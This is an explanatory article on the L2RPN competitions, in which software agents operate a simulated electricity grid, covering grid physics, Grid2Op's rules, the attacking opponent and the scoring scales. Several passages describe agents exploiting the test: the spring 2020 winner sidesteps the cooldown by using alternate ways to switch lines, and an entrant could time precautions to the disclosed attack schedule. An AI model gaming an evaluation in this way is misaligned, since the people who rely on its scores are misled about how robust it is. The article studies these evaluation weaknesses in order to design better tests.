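# What AI Grid-Operation Competitions Reveal About Evaluating Agents Under Rare Contingencies

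## How a power grid is operated and simulated for agents

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which software agents operate a simulated electricity grid. RTE, the company that runs the French high-voltage grid, started the series in 2019 and ran it with research and industry partners until 2023. Entrants write an agent that reads the state of the grid every five simulated minutes and may change how the grid's parts connect or, in most editions, how much the power stations produce. A run usually lasts one simulated week, during which demand and wind and solar output vary and lines are taken out of service for maintenance. The agent succeeds if every customer still has power at the end. From late 2020, most editions also included an opponent, a part of the simulation that cuts lines to test the agent.

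Grid engineers call the unplanned loss of a line or other grid element a contingency. Contingencies and the overloads that follow them are rare, as Marot, Donnot and colleagues noted in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), but operators have to manage them closely because a badly handled one can cause a blackout. Anyone designing a test around these events has to decide which failures to include, how often they occur, and what counts as handling them successfully. The L2RPN organisers made these decisions publicly several times, and the consequences became visible when other people's agents were tested.

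### Flows, overloads and cascades

A transmission grid carries power at high voltage over long distances, from generators to substations near towns and factories. Lines and generators connect at substations, where transformers lower the voltage for the local networks that serve homes. Operators in a control centre can switch lines and substations remotely and instruct generators to produce more or less, but they cannot send a particular generator's output to a particular customer. Power spreads over all available paths, and more of it takes the paths with lower resistance, as Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020), the organisers' white paper for newcomers.

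Current heats a power line in proportion to the square of the current. A hot line expands and sags, and if it sags far enough, electricity can jump to the ground or to an object below, which is called a flashover. Kelly and colleagues attribute the 2003 North American blackout to a flashover from a sagging line. Every line therefore has a thermal limit, and protection equipment disconnects a line that stays above its limit to keep it from sagging onto something or melting. Line loading, written ρ, is the flow on a line divided by its thermal limit, and is the usual measure of how close the line is to that limit. A line at 0.8 has a fifth of its capacity to spare, and a line above 1 is overloaded.

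When a line disconnects, customers go on drawing the same power, and the flow that the line carried moves to the remaining paths. Some of these may then exceed their own limits and disconnect in turn. This is a cascade. Suppose that three lines, A, B and C, run side by side from a power station to a city that needs 200 megawatts (MW). A has half the resistance of B or C, so it carries half of the power and the other two carry a quarter each. (The example ignores losses and the finer points of alternating current.)

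| | Line A (limit 150 MW) | Line B (limit 90 MW) | Line C (limit 130 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines in service | 100 MW, loading 0.67 | 50 MW, loading 0.56 | 50 MW, loading 0.38 |
| After A fails | out | 100 MW, loading 1.11 | 100 MW, loading 0.77 |
| After B disconnects | out | out | 200 MW, loading 1.54 |

At first, the busiest line runs at only two thirds of its limit. Then lightning disconnects line A. B and C have equal resistance, so they share the 200 MW evenly, which puts B 11% over its limit. If nobody acts, B disconnects after some minutes, leaving C to carry all 200 MW. That overloads C, and it disconnects too. The city loses all its power even though B and C together could have carried 220 MW, because the flow did not divide in a way that kept both lines within their limits.

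### The N-1 rule, prevention and correction

Operators guard against such cascades with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single element. In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) distinguish instantaneous and continuous forms of this problem. In the instantaneous form, the grid must survive the loss of any one element at a given moment. In the continuous form, the loss may come at any point in a given period, and the grid's configuration must also remain acceptable for the hours after it.

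The three-line grid fails the instantaneous test because losing A starts a cascade. If B fails, A carries 133 MW and C 67 MW, both within their limits, and losing C is harmless too. An operator who looked only at present loadings would miss the danger, which appears only in a calculation with A removed.

An operator can deal with this in two ways. A preventive operator makes the grid safe before anything fails. For example, if a generator on the city's side of the lines produces 30 MW and the distant power station produces 30 MW less, the three lines together carry 170 MW, and losing A would leave B at 0.94 and C at 0.65. A corrective operator keeps the lines carrying 200 MW and acts only after A fails, in the few minutes before B disconnects. Prevention costs money every day, although A rarely fails. Correction costs nothing until the failure happens, but it works only if a remedy exists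 and somebody finds it in time.

Control rooms use both preventive and curative actions. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, a company that entered the 2023 competition, describes a day-ahead plan of preventive actions based on forecasts, with "curative" actions in real time when forecasts prove wrong or an element fails. Checking for safety in advance is becoming harder. Omnes and colleagues say that operators used to examine the coming hours at three-hour intervals and are moving towards 15-minute intervals, at which they don't have enough computing time to study the possible loss of every element.

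The distinction matters for evaluation because survival alone does not show which of the two kinds of robustness an agent has. An agent that survives the loss of A may have prepared for it, or may have been in a dangerous state and found a remedy afterwards. It may also have been lucky in when A failed, since a line that is critical at the evening peak may not be needed at night.

### Topology actions and redispatching

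The remedies fall into two main groups that differ greatly in cost. Topology actions change how parts of the grid are connected. The simplest switches a line in or out. The other kind rearranges connections inside a substation, where lines, generators and customers attach to metal conductors called busbars. When all of these elements are attached to the same busbar, the substation acts as a single junction. If an operator moves some of them to a second busbar, the substation becomes two separate junctions, and the flows around it change.

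In the example, suppose the city consists of two districts that need 80 MW and 120 MW. After A has failed, the operator can split the city's substation so that B supplies only the smaller district and C only the larger one. B then runs at 0.89 and C at 0.92, which removes the overload without changing any generator's output. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), describes the cost of such actions as negligible.

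However, the split leaves each district dependent on one line, so a second failure would cut one of them off. Making the split in advance would not have secured the grid either, because with only three lines, any split leaves one district with at most one line. In this small grid, the cheap action can therefore only correct a problem after a failure. Satisfying the N-1 rule beforehand requires a change in generation, which costs money. Larger grids offer more choices, and a topology action is sometimes preventive as well, but the example shows how an agent that tries to save money can end up relying on correction.

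Redispatching means paying generators to change their output. It is expensive because the operator overrides the electricity market's result, replacing cheaper power with more expensive power and compensating the producers. Operators can also curtail (limit) wind or solar output and charge or discharge batteries. Kelly and colleagues rank the remedies from cheapest to most expensive: line switching, splitting or coupling busbars, redispatching, and disconnecting customers.

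Topology actions are cheap and would solve more problems if good ones were easier to find. With two busbars, a substation with n attached elements allows 2ⁿ assignments, or half as many if those that differ only by swapping the busbars are counted once. That gives 32 arrangements for six elements and 32,768 for sixteen. These counts cover a single substation at a single moment, and they multiply when substations are combined. Some arrangements are useless or unsafe, but identifying them takes computation. Van der Sar and colleagues note that exact optimisation over these configurations is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every such problem efficiently as it grows. Human operators rely on experience and familiar manoeuvres. RTE hoped that a trained agent could quickly pick out useful manoeuvres, including some that operators overlook.

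### How an agent learns and acts

The organisers set up the competitions to explore reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each step t, the agent observes a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a numerical reward r(s_t, a_t). A policy is the rule that selects actions from states, today usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to increase the expected value of the sum Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t). The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Learning is hard partly because an action can look good now and do harm many steps later. Training requires a simulator because an untrained agent's errors could cause blackouts on a real grid. Entrants could choose their own training reward, but the organisers ranked the agents by a separate score. Entrants could also submit agents that relied on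 hand-written rules or search, with little or no learning.

The simulator is Grid2Op, an open-source Python package that RTE developed. The 2019 edition used its predecessor, pypownet. A Grid2Op scenario contains prepared series of demand, generation and maintenance at five-minute intervals, so one week is 2,016 steps. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how a step works in the late 2020 edition, and the basic loop is the same in the other editions that use Grid2Op.

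The agent receives an observation of the complete grid, including the flow on every line, production and consumption at every point, and how long any disconnected line has been out. It may then test actions with the simulate function, which estimates the flows each would produce, much as an operator checks a manoeuvre before carrying it out. The estimate uses forecasts of demand and generation, which can be wrong, and does not account for contingencies that have yet to occur. Once the agent chooses an action, which may be to do nothing, Grid2Op checks it against the rules. The simulation then advances five minutes, updating demand and generation and applying any scheduled maintenance or attack. A power-flow solver recomputes the flow on every line using the equations for alternating current, and the agent receives the next observation.

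Simulating every action would take too long. The late 2020 edition offered more than 70,000 discrete topology actions alongside continuous changes to generation, and the organisers limited running time on the evaluation server to 30 minutes. An agent therefore had to narrow the list of actions before simulating any of them.

### The rules of the simulation

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the 2021 edition, states that an overloaded line disconnects after about 15 minutes. This fits the default described in *Parameters*, Grid2Op's documentation of the simulator's settings, where a line can stay overloaded for two consecutive steps and disconnects if the overload continues. A much heavier overload, twice the thermal limit in the documentation's example, disconnects the line immediately. By default, a line disconnected by protection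 stays out for at least ten steps, or 50 minutes. Maintenance and attacks can keep a line out for several hours.

The agent's actions are also limited. In one step it may rearrange one substation and switch one line. After acting on an element, it must wait through a cooldown before acting on that element again, typically three steps (15 minutes) in the competitions. Under Grid2Op's *Rules of the Game*, the simulator replaces a forbidden action with doing nothing, so the agent loses its chance to act in that step.

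The overload rule leaves an agent little time to act within these limits. In the three-line example, it would have only two or three decisions between the failure of A and the disconnection of B. A remedy that requires changes at four substations would come too late unless the agent had begun it before the failure. A wrong switch is also hard to undo, because the cooldown on that substation lasts about as long as the overloaded line stays connected. An agent in Grid2Op therefore has to find a short remedy quickly and, in harder cases, prepare before the failure.

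A scenario ends early, in a "game over", when some demand is no longer supplied. Van der Sar and colleagues also count the isolation of a generator as a game over. Losing one substation's customers ends the run just as a collapse of the whole grid does. An agent therefore can't use the human operators' last remedy, which is to disconnect one district to save the others.

The agent manages less than a human operator does. On a real grid, voltage must also stay within a set range, typically 90% to 110% of its nominal value, and generation must equal demand from moment to moment. An imbalance shifts the frequency of the alternating current away from 50 hertz in Europe or 60 in North America, and a deviation of roughly 2 hertz is likely to bring down the whole grid. Grid2Op handles both tasks for the agent. When an agent redispatches one generator, the environment adjusts others so that total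 generation still matches load. The white paper also leaves out the millisecond-scale action of protection equipment. This leaves the agent with the thermal problem of keeping flows below line limits, so some kinds of real failure cannot occur in these tests.

The list does not include the N-1 rule. van der Sar and colleagues point out that the basic rules correspond to an "N-0" setting, in which the grid has to work only with the elements currently in service. An agent can leave the three-line grid exposed all week without breaking a rule, and the exposure has consequences only if A fails at a bad moment. The opponent introduces such failures into the simulation, so an agent's incentive to operate securely depends on which lines the opponent cuts and when.

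### The editions from 2019 to 2023

The organisers made the task harder in stages, with bigger grids, more kinds of action and new demands on the agent. All the grids derive from two standard synthetic test cases, IEEE 14 and IEEE 118, which have 14 and 118 substations. The 36-substation grid is a section of IEEE 118. Grid2Op's *Available environments* gives the grid sizes from 2020 on and shows which environments include an opponent. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) describes the batteries and energy mix of the 2022 edition.

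The Grid2Op list marks redispatching as available in the spring 2020 competition, but van der Sar and colleagues describe that edition as limited to topology actions. There were two contests in 2023. The table covers the one that RTE organised with the Paris region, Île-de-France. The other, *L2RPN Delft 2023* (2023), was hosted on CodaLab and ran from June to September.

| Edition | Grid | Lines attacked? | What was new |
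|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 substations, 20 lines | No | First edition; topology actions only, no maintenance |
| Spring 2020 | 36 substations, 59 lines | No | Larger grid, planned maintenance |
| Late 2020, robustness track | 36 substations, 59 lines | Yes, one at a time | The opponent |
| Late 2020, adaptability track | 118 substations, 186 lines | No | Full-size grid; unfamiliar energy mixes with 10% to 30% renewables |
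| 2021 | 36 substations, 59 lines | Yes, one at a time | Alarms: the agent warns that it expects to fail soon in a region |
| 2022 | 118 substations, 186 lines | Yes, one at a time | Seven batteries; under 3% of electricity from fossil fuels |
| 2023 | 118 substations, 186 lines | Yes, up to three at once | Alerts: the agent warns that it could not cope with the loss of a particular line; three zones, with separate actions in each; forecasts up to an hour ahead |

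## The 2019 and spring 2020 competitions, run without attacks

The first two editions tested agents under ordinary stress from demand peaks, bursts of solar output and, in 2020, planned maintenance. No opponent cut lines by surprise. These editions are the baseline for the later ones, and they produced a way of building agents that later winners kept.

The organisers, Marot and colleagues, accepted the point, from earlier work by Dalal and colleagues, that rare contingencies need close management. They still excluded contingencies and maintenance from the first test because, on such a small grid, losing a line would usually leave the agent with no way to recover.

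### How the 2019 test scored an agent

According to Serré and colleagues, the 2019 grid had 14 substations, 11 points of demand and 5 generators. Two corridors of lines, one in the west and one in the east, connect its southern and northern halves. The organisers set the thermal limits so that overloads would appear mainly in the western corridor. They avoided limits that would overload both corridors at once, because that would leave no path for rerouting the power. When no agent acted, the constrained lines were overloaded about 3% of the time, at fairly regular hours. Over 50 month-long scenarios, Marot and colleagues counted 3,230 overloads on Wednesday evenings and none between two and five in the morning on any day.

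Agents earned points for spare capacity. If ρ is the loading of a line, its margin is max(0, 1 − ρ), and the score at each step is a sum over all lines:

Score(t) = Σ [1 − (1 − margin)²]

For a line below its limit, the term in brackets is 1 − ρ². Lowering ρ from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore adds 0.17 points, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 adds only 0.05. An overloaded line earns nothing, however large the overload. An illegal action reduced the score for that step to zero, and a game over did the same for the whole scenario, so a blackout in the last five minutes of a three-day run gave the same score as one on the first morning.

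The final ranking was based on ten secret scenarios, each lasting between one and three days. According to *Learning to Run a Power Network in a sustainable world* (Marot, 2020), a set of slides for prospective entrants, the do-nothing agent could finish only two of them. The organisers' simple baselines could solve six of the other eight. Agents had 20 minutes of computing time per scenario, ten times what the do-nothing agent needed, which limited how many actions they could simulate.

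### The two winners of 2019

About 100 people signed up, and three teams finished all ten scenarios. L2RPN's *Competitions*, the organisers' results page, lists a team from GEIRINA, a research subsidiary of China's State Grid, first and a team called Learning_RL second. The other team to finish all ten also came from GEIRINA.

GEIRINA's agent used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. The team chose the "dueling" version, in which the network estimates the value of the state and the relative advantage of each action separately, then combines them. To avoid starting from random behaviour, the team first analysed which topologies had most influence on a sample of grid states, and used imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy good choices before improving on them by trial and error. During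 the test, the network only proposed actions. A hand-written rule told the agent to do nothing while every line was below 80% of its limit, and above that level the agent checked the network's proposals with the simulate function. Marot and colleagues compare this to a cautious expert validating an assistant's suggestions.

Learning_RL was the only team whose agent never called the simulate function during the test. The team trained it with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how good the resulting states are, while several copies of the agent gather experience in parallel. Training followed a curriculum that began with an easier task and moved to the real rules later. In the easier task, game overs were switched off and time ran faster, so the agent met many different situations quickly. The team also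 replaced the official score with its own training reward. The official score is flat above the thermal limit, so an agent gets no credit for reducing an overload from 1.4 to 1.1 times that limit. The finished agent acted at only two substations.

The organisers then ran the leading agents on a larger batch of month-long scenarios from the training data. GEIRINA's agent failed on 5 of them and Learning_RL's on 11. An expert system called Smart Dispatcher, which had failed one of the ten test scenarios, failed on 9, fewer than the runner-up, Learning_RL, which had beaten it in the competition. The official test had covered a total of at most 30 simulated days, too few to rank these agents reliably even on ordinary stress. Scenario length may also have mattered, since GEIRINA's agent tended to drift from the grid's original topology, which the organisers thought might be harmful in long runs.

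They also compared two agents with an "oracle", a calculation that used full knowledge of each scenario to find a near-optimal sequence of topologies. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and the oracle scores 100, GEIRINA's agent averaged about 72 over the ten scenarios and Smart Dispatcher about 43. The oracle changed the topology every two or three steps, while the learning agents acted rarely. Marot and colleagues concluded that entrants had concentrated on survival, because a single game over was enough to keep a team from winning.

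### Spring 2020: a larger grid and planned maintenance

The spring 2020 edition moved to a grid with 36 substations, 59 lines, 22 generators and 37 points of demand. A survey by van der Sar and colleagues puts the number of available actions at about 65,000. Grid2Op's list of environments includes a training set for the competition equivalent to 240 years of operation. According to CodaLab's competition page, *L2RPN WCCI 2020 Competition* (2020), the test phase began on 30 June and each model ran only once on the final data.

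The organisers also changed the scoring scale. In *Score Issue*, a post on the forum of a 14-substation practice competition, djmax008 (2020) asked why an agent had scored zero after finishing a scenario without a blackout. The organiser Benjamin Donnot replied that a score of 100 meant the agent had finished and greatly reduced energy losses, 0 meant it had matched the do-nothing agent, and −100 meant it had failed everything. An agent that only survived an easy scenario therefore scored zero, because the do-nothing agent survived it too.

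A team from KAIST, a South Korean university, won with a score of 75.72. *1st Place at L2RPN Challenge 2020 WCCI*, an account by one of its members, reports that the agent passed every 72-hour test scenario and that only 7 of 50 teams scored above zero. The other 43 teams' agents did no better overall than leaving the grid alone. The same account mentions sudden outages, but Grid2Op's list shows maintenance and no opponent in this edition.

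### One decision, step by step

By the summer of 2020, the leading agents shared much of their structure, which the three-line grid can illustrate. Suppose line A is out for planned maintenance, so B and C share the city's demand equally. Early in the morning, the city needs 140 MW. B's loading is 0.78 and C's is 0.54. Both are below the activation threshold, set here at 0.8 as in GEIRINA's agent, so the agent does nothing and its neural network does not run.

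Five minutes later, demand reaches 145 MW and B passes the threshold at 0.81. The agent now searches for an action in a list its designers have already shortened. Learning_RL began this in 2019 by removing the duplicates that come from swapping a substation's two busbars. The team that came third in spring 2020 cut the list much further. It kept 596 actions, under 1% of the total, choosing them partly from simulations and partly at random.

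The network ranks the actions on the short list, and the agent simulates the highest-ranked ones and the option of doing nothing. Here the city's two districts draw 58 and 87 MW.

| Action | Line B | Line C | Highest loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Split the city's substation, with B supplying the smaller district | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Split it the other way round | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
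| Switch B off | out | 1.12 | 1.12 |

The agent chooses the first split, which gives the lowest maximum. Simulation matters because a neural network that is usually right can still rank a harmful action first. In this example, simulation would catch a proposal to switch B off.

When the maintenance ends, a fixed rule reconnects line A as soon as the simulator allows. Lines in Grid2Op stay disconnected until the agent reconnects them, so without such a rule an agent could lose one line after another during a scenario. The KAIST team introduced this rule, which meant its neural network did not have to learn line switching.

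These methods are still in use. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) describes curriculum training, the activation threshold and the removal of duplicate actions as default standards in the field. In *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) also have their agent decide only when the grid enters a hazardous state. How much learning contributed is harder to isolate. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) describes the winning agents as expert rules and brute-force simulation, with reinforcement learning added to improve planning and raise performance further. A high score therefore reflects the whole system, including the rules its designers wrote by hand.

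### The spring 2020 winner

Yoon and colleagues describe the KAIST agent, the semi-Markov afterstate actor-critic, in *Winning the L2RPN Challenge*. Each part of the agent's name refers to a way of making the problem smaller.

"Semi-Markov" refers to the timing of decisions. With an activation threshold, an agent chooses an action only when a line becomes heavily loaded, so the interval between choices varies. If it acts at step t and the next dangerous state comes τ steps later, it learns from the whole interval at once:

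r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{τ−1} r_{t+τ−1} + γ^τ V(s_{t+τ})

V is the estimated value of the state in which the agent must decide again. Long calm periods no longer fill the training data with decisions to do nothing, and the agent gets more direct feedback on whether its last intervention kept the grid safe.

An afterstate is the situation just after the agent's move and before the environment responds. The KAIST agent learned to choose a target configuration for the grid, its "goal topology", instead of learning a separate value for every action. Any arrangement of the substations can be described by one busbar choice for each of the grid's 177 elements (the 118 ends of its 59 lines, 22 generators and 37 points of demand). This takes far fewer outputs than rating actions individually, which needs some 65,000. The agent's neural network also followed the grid's structure, passing information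 between connected substations.

Since an agent may rearrange only one substation per step, reaching a goal topology can take several steps. A higher-level policy chose the goal, and a lower-level rule chose the order in which to rearrange the substations. The team tried four such rules, one of which starts with the substations whose lines carry the heaviest loads. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2023) later reused that rule in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization*. They also criticise the team's design, because the agent tends to settle on one effective configuration and to respond little when conditions change.

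The organisers' slides fit that description. Marot shows that changes at three substations gave the agent a robust topology. He also describes its "smart but risky" habit of disconnecting an overloaded line before the protection equipment could. This kept the line available, whereas protection would have locked it out for a time. The agent also avoided the normal cooldown by using the several ways Grid2Op provides to connect and disconnect a line. But while the line is out, the grid has one fewer path, and losing another could be serious. The competition had no opponent to cause that loss, so the agent benefited from the manoeuvre without facing its main danger.

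### What the missing outages left untested

With all three lines in service and a demand of 200 MW, every loading in the example grid is below 0.8. An agent with the usual threshold therefore does nothing, although the loss of A would start a cascade. Under the 2019 formula it scores 2.10 of a possible 3 points at every step. If it split the city's substation so that A alone supplied the larger district, losing A would black out that district immediately, instead of leaving the agent a few minutes to find a remedy. Its score would still fall only to 2.07. Guarding against a line loss in advance hardly affected the score, so agents had little reason to learn to do it.

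The tests measured a kind of corrective skill, but mostly on problems that build up gradually. In the maintenance example, if demand keeps rising by 5 MW per step, line B takes another 35 minutes to go from 0.81 to its limit. If line A fails unexpectedly at 200 MW, B is already overloaded at the next observation, and the activation threshold has given no early warning. Planned maintenance also removes a line, but the agent can see it in the schedule beforehand.

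Shortening the action list is also risky, because a designer who keeps the actions that help most often in ordinary scenarios may discard one that is useful only after a particular line has failed. The 2019 and spring 2020 results would not reveal the omission, and KAIST's clean record on the test scenarios does not rule it out. The organisers later tested some of these weaknesses by comparing spring 2020 agents with agents trained against an opponent.

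## How the 2020 robustness track attacked and scored its agents

In the second half of 2020, RTE and its partners ran a competition alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Its robustness track added an opponent to the 36-substation grid from the spring competition. Marot and colleagues describe the opponent as the only difference between the two contests, though van der Sar and colleagues also list redispatching as new. An agent could now lose a line on any day of the week, without warning in the maintenance schedule.

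### How the opponent picked a time and a line

At each step, the opponent receives the same observation as the agent and either disconnects a line or does nothing. Without limits, it could black out a town by cutting every line that leads there, according to *Opponent Modeling*, a page of Grid2Op's documentation. Omnes and colleagues, who designed the opponent, therefore let it cut only one line at a time, once in each 24-hour period, from a list of ten.

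Those ten are also the lines that go out of service for maintenance. Omnes and colleagues chose them to limit the difficulty, since agents already had to manage without them during planned work. The other 49 lines went out only when protection equipment disconnected them after an overload or when the agent switched them off.

Each attack disconnected a line for four hours, or 48 steps, and the agent could not reconnect it sooner, so any remedy had to hold while demand changed. In the three-line grid, splitting the city's substation after losing A leaves B at 0.89 and C at 0.92. If demand in both districts rises by 10% before A comes back, C reaches 1.02 and the agent needs a second remedy.

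The opponent drew the time of each attack at random, with every step in the 24-hour period equally likely. Two attacks could begin four hours apart, one late on Monday and the next early on Tuesday, or almost two days apart. In Grid2Op's code, the periods follow one another from the start of the scenario, so an agent that has just survived an attack is normally safe until the next period. If no attack has come yet, the chance of one in the next hour rises from 1 in 24 at the start of the period to 1 in 6 after 18 hours, because the attack has to come in the time that remains. Lightning doesn't follow such a schedule, but an entrant who knew that the attacks did could build an agent that took precautions late in a quiet period and dropped them after the attack.

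The choice of line depended on how busy each line was at that moment compared with its own average. If ρ_i is the current loading of line i and α_i its average loading, the probability that the opponent cuts line i is

P(i) = (ρ_i / α_i) / Σ_j (ρ_j / α_j)

where the sum runs over the attackable lines still in service. The organisers' published averages for the ten lines range from 0.2 to 0.6. The following example uses three lines with invented loadings.

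| | Line P | Line Q | Line R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current loading, ρ | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average loading, α | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Ratio, ρ/α | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Probability of attack | 33% | 22% | 44% |

The ratios add up to 4.5, and each line's probability is its share of that total. Line R is the most likely target even though it is using only 40% of its capacity, because it is carrying twice its usual load. Without the division by averages, P would have a 50% chance of being attacked and R only 22%. Marot and colleagues summarise the rule as disconnecting one of the most loaded lines, but more precisely, it favours lines carrying more than usual. Grid2Op's code also leaves out lines already disconnected. If P were out for maintenance, Q would have a one-in-three chance and R two in three.

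The agent influences these probabilities because they depend on current flows. If it moves power away from R until R's loading falls to 0.20, and the other two lines stay as they are, R's ratio drops to 1.0 and its chance of attack to 29%. Two agents running the same week could therefore lose different lines. The organisers accepted this in the 2021 competition too. In their paper on it, Marot and colleagues say that every entrant faced the same attack times and durations in the evaluation scenarios, but not necessarily attacks on the same lines.

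### Dangerous attacks or evenly spread ones

Omnes and colleagues began with an ideal opponent that would choose its attacks to make the agent's total reward as low as possible, a more demanding test than a weighted lottery. An agent that could withstand this opponent could withstand any other under the same limits. The Grid2Op documentation describes a similar "oracle" opponent, which works out the worst line to cut for a given agent and then cuts it.

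Such an opponent is hard to build, because the worst attack depends on the agent. Training one would have required a set of reliable and varied agents to train it against, and Omnes and colleagues did not attempt it. They also had a reason not to want a pure worst case. An opponent that always cuts the most dangerous line is predictable, and real failures are spread over many lines. They therefore gave the opponent a second aim, to spread its attacks fairly evenly, and wrote the two together as a quantity for it to minimise:

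E[ Σ R_t + μ · max |n_i − n_j| ]

R_t is the agent's reward at step t, and n_i is the number of times the opponent has attacked line i during the scenario. The second term is the difference in attack counts between the most and least attacked lines. Only damage matters when μ is zero, but a very large μ forces the opponent to spread its attacks as evenly as possible, even if some of them are harmless.

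The three-line grid shows how much the two aims can differ. With all lines in service, their flows rise and fall together. If the city needs 150 MW on average and 200 MW now, each line is at 1.33 times its average loading, and the competition's rule would give each a one-in-three chance of attack. Only the loss of A starts a cascade, so two attacks in three would do no harm. An opponent that calculated the consequences would cut A every time. Entrants would soon notice, and their agents would learn to guard only against losing A.

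The organisers used the weighted lottery as a workable approximation instead of solving the equation for the competition. Weighting by current loading makes the attacks somewhat more dangerous than random ones, and dividing by the average keeps a few busy lines from receiving most of them. Loading is only a rough guide to danger, because it does not show whether the rest of the grid can carry the line's power. The organisers shifted the balance slightly in 2021, when the opponent kept the same ten lines but could attack the most attacked line up to four times as often as the least attacked.

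The robustness track ran each week once, so it tested only a sample of the possible attacks, however those attacks are weighted. A full check of the continuous N-1 problem would replay the same week many times, changing the line attacked or the time of attack in each run. A completed week contained about seven attacks, so at least three of the ten lines were normally not attacked that week. An agent that completed all 24 weeks of the test would have survived about 168 attacks, an average of about 17 per line.

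### What the entrants knew beforehand

The organisers disclosed all of this to entrants and hid only the test weeks. CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), the rules page for entrants, introduces the opponent with the words "which we disclose to you", and the starting kit included a notebook about it. Entrants could download the grid with the opponent already installed and train against it for as long as they liked.

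This allowed far more practice than any control room could offer. The smaller of the two training sets in Grid2Op's list has about 4.6 million steps, or some 16,000 simulated days. At one attack a day, an agent that survived throughout would lose each of the ten lines about 1,600 times in a single pass through the data. A second pass would have new, randomly drawn attack times and lines.

There were good reasons to tell entrants how the opponent would attack. Omnes and colleagues wanted to find out whether practice against an opponent would make agents robust, and entrants could not practise against one that was kept secret. Grid operators also work from a known list of contingencies, although theirs normally covers all the lines and transformers on the grid. However, disclosure meant that the test could measure only how well agents handled failures they had rehearsed. Contingencies that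 are rare on real grids occurred daily in the competition, with a published probability.

### How a week became a score

Survival was the main thing the organisers wanted, but they measured it in money. CodaLab's rules define a cost for each moment of the scenario. While the grid is running, it is the price of the energy lost as heat in the lines plus the price of redispatching:

c(t) = E_loss(t) · p(t) + 2 · E_redispatch(t) · p(t)

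Here p(t) is the marginal price of electricity. The factor of 2 reflects paying one generator to produce more and another to produce less. From a game over until the scheduled end of the week, the cost is the total demand multiplied by a price higher than p(t), with no partial restoration.

These sums are large and hard to compare, so the organisers converted each week's total to a scale with four fixed points.

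| Score | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| −100 | Blackout from the first step |
| 0 | The cost of the do-nothing agent in the same week |
| 80 | The week completed with ordinary energy losses and no redispatching |
| 100 | The week completed with energy losses 20% lower |

Grid2Op's scoring code draws straight lines between these points. Since a blackout costs so much more than running the grid, the score depends mostly on how long the agent lasts. If demand is constant and running costs are small enough to ignore, the calculation is short. Let T be the 2,016 steps of the week, d the step at which the do-nothing agent fails and n the step at which the tested agent fails:

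- if n is at least d, the score is 80 × (n − d) / (T − d)
- if n is less than d, the score is −100 × (d − n) / d

If the do-nothing agent fails after 30 steps, an agent that fails after 24 steps, half an hour earlier, scores −20, while one that lasts half an hour longer than the do-nothing agent scores 0.24. The same half-hour difference therefore changes the score about 80 times as much below zero as above it. If the do-nothing agent had lasted 1,000 steps, an agent that failed half an hour earlier would have lost only 0.6 points. In their review of the competition, Marot and colleagues called the scale "a bit too harsh" around zero, where agents had lost up to 20 points over a few steps, and suggested softening it.

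This matters for a test of rare failures because an agent that intervenes can easily fail a little sooner than one that does nothing, for example by switching a line or splitting a substation just before an attack that makes the change harmful. That is a real fault, but the number of points the agent loses depends mainly on how early the do-nothing agent fails that week.

In weeks that the do-nothing agent completes, the 80-point mark does not apply, and an agent can earn points only by lowering energy losses. An agent that fails halfway through such a week scores about −50. These weeks can therefore lower an agent's average score a lot but can hardly raise it.

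Prevention, by contrast, took few points off an agent's score. By the formula above, an agent that guarded against attacks by redispatching 1% of total demand all week would add 2% of the price of the demand to its costs, which over 168 hours is less than the cost of three and a half hours of blackout. In a week that the do-nothing agent loses early, the cautious agent would give up fewer than two points to protect 80. The 2019 score had not rewarded such caution. Under the 2020 score, however, an agent that found a remedy at the last moment also received about 80.

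No agent won the last 20 points, which were for cheaper operation. Marot and colleagues wondered how hard that task was and how large an incentive entrants would need to attempt it. An error in the published scoring code may also explain the result. The code should calculate energy losses by subtracting demand from generation, but it loads the demand figures for both. The losses therefore come out as zero, and an agent would score 100 only if the week cost nothing to run. On that scale, cutting losses by 20% would earn 4 points instead of 20. If the competition's server ran the same code in 2020, no agent could have earned the full 20 points.

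### One average for different records

The leaderboard showed the plain average of the 24 weekly scores. For example, an agent might complete 16 weeks at 80 points each and score zero in the other eight because it failed at the same moment as the do-nothing agent. Its average would be (16 × 80 + 8 × 0) / 24 = 53.3.

Other agents can reach the same figure with very different records. The table assumes that the do-nothing agent always fails after exactly 24 hours, and it again ignores running costs and changes in demand.

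| | Weeks completed | Blackouts | When the blackouts happen | Score in each failed week | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 16 | 8 | After 24 hours | 0 | 53.3 |
| Agent Y | 0 | 24 | After five days | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Agent Z | 18 | 6 | After about 17½ hours | −26.7 | 53.3 |

Agent Y blacks out the grid every week, and Agent Z in one week out of four. A grid operator would be unlikely to consider them equally good. Y earns its points by keeping the grid running longer before each blackout, which is useful for agent developers to know but of little benefit to customers. Z has the fewest blackouts of the three agents, but it loses that advantage in the scoring because they come early.

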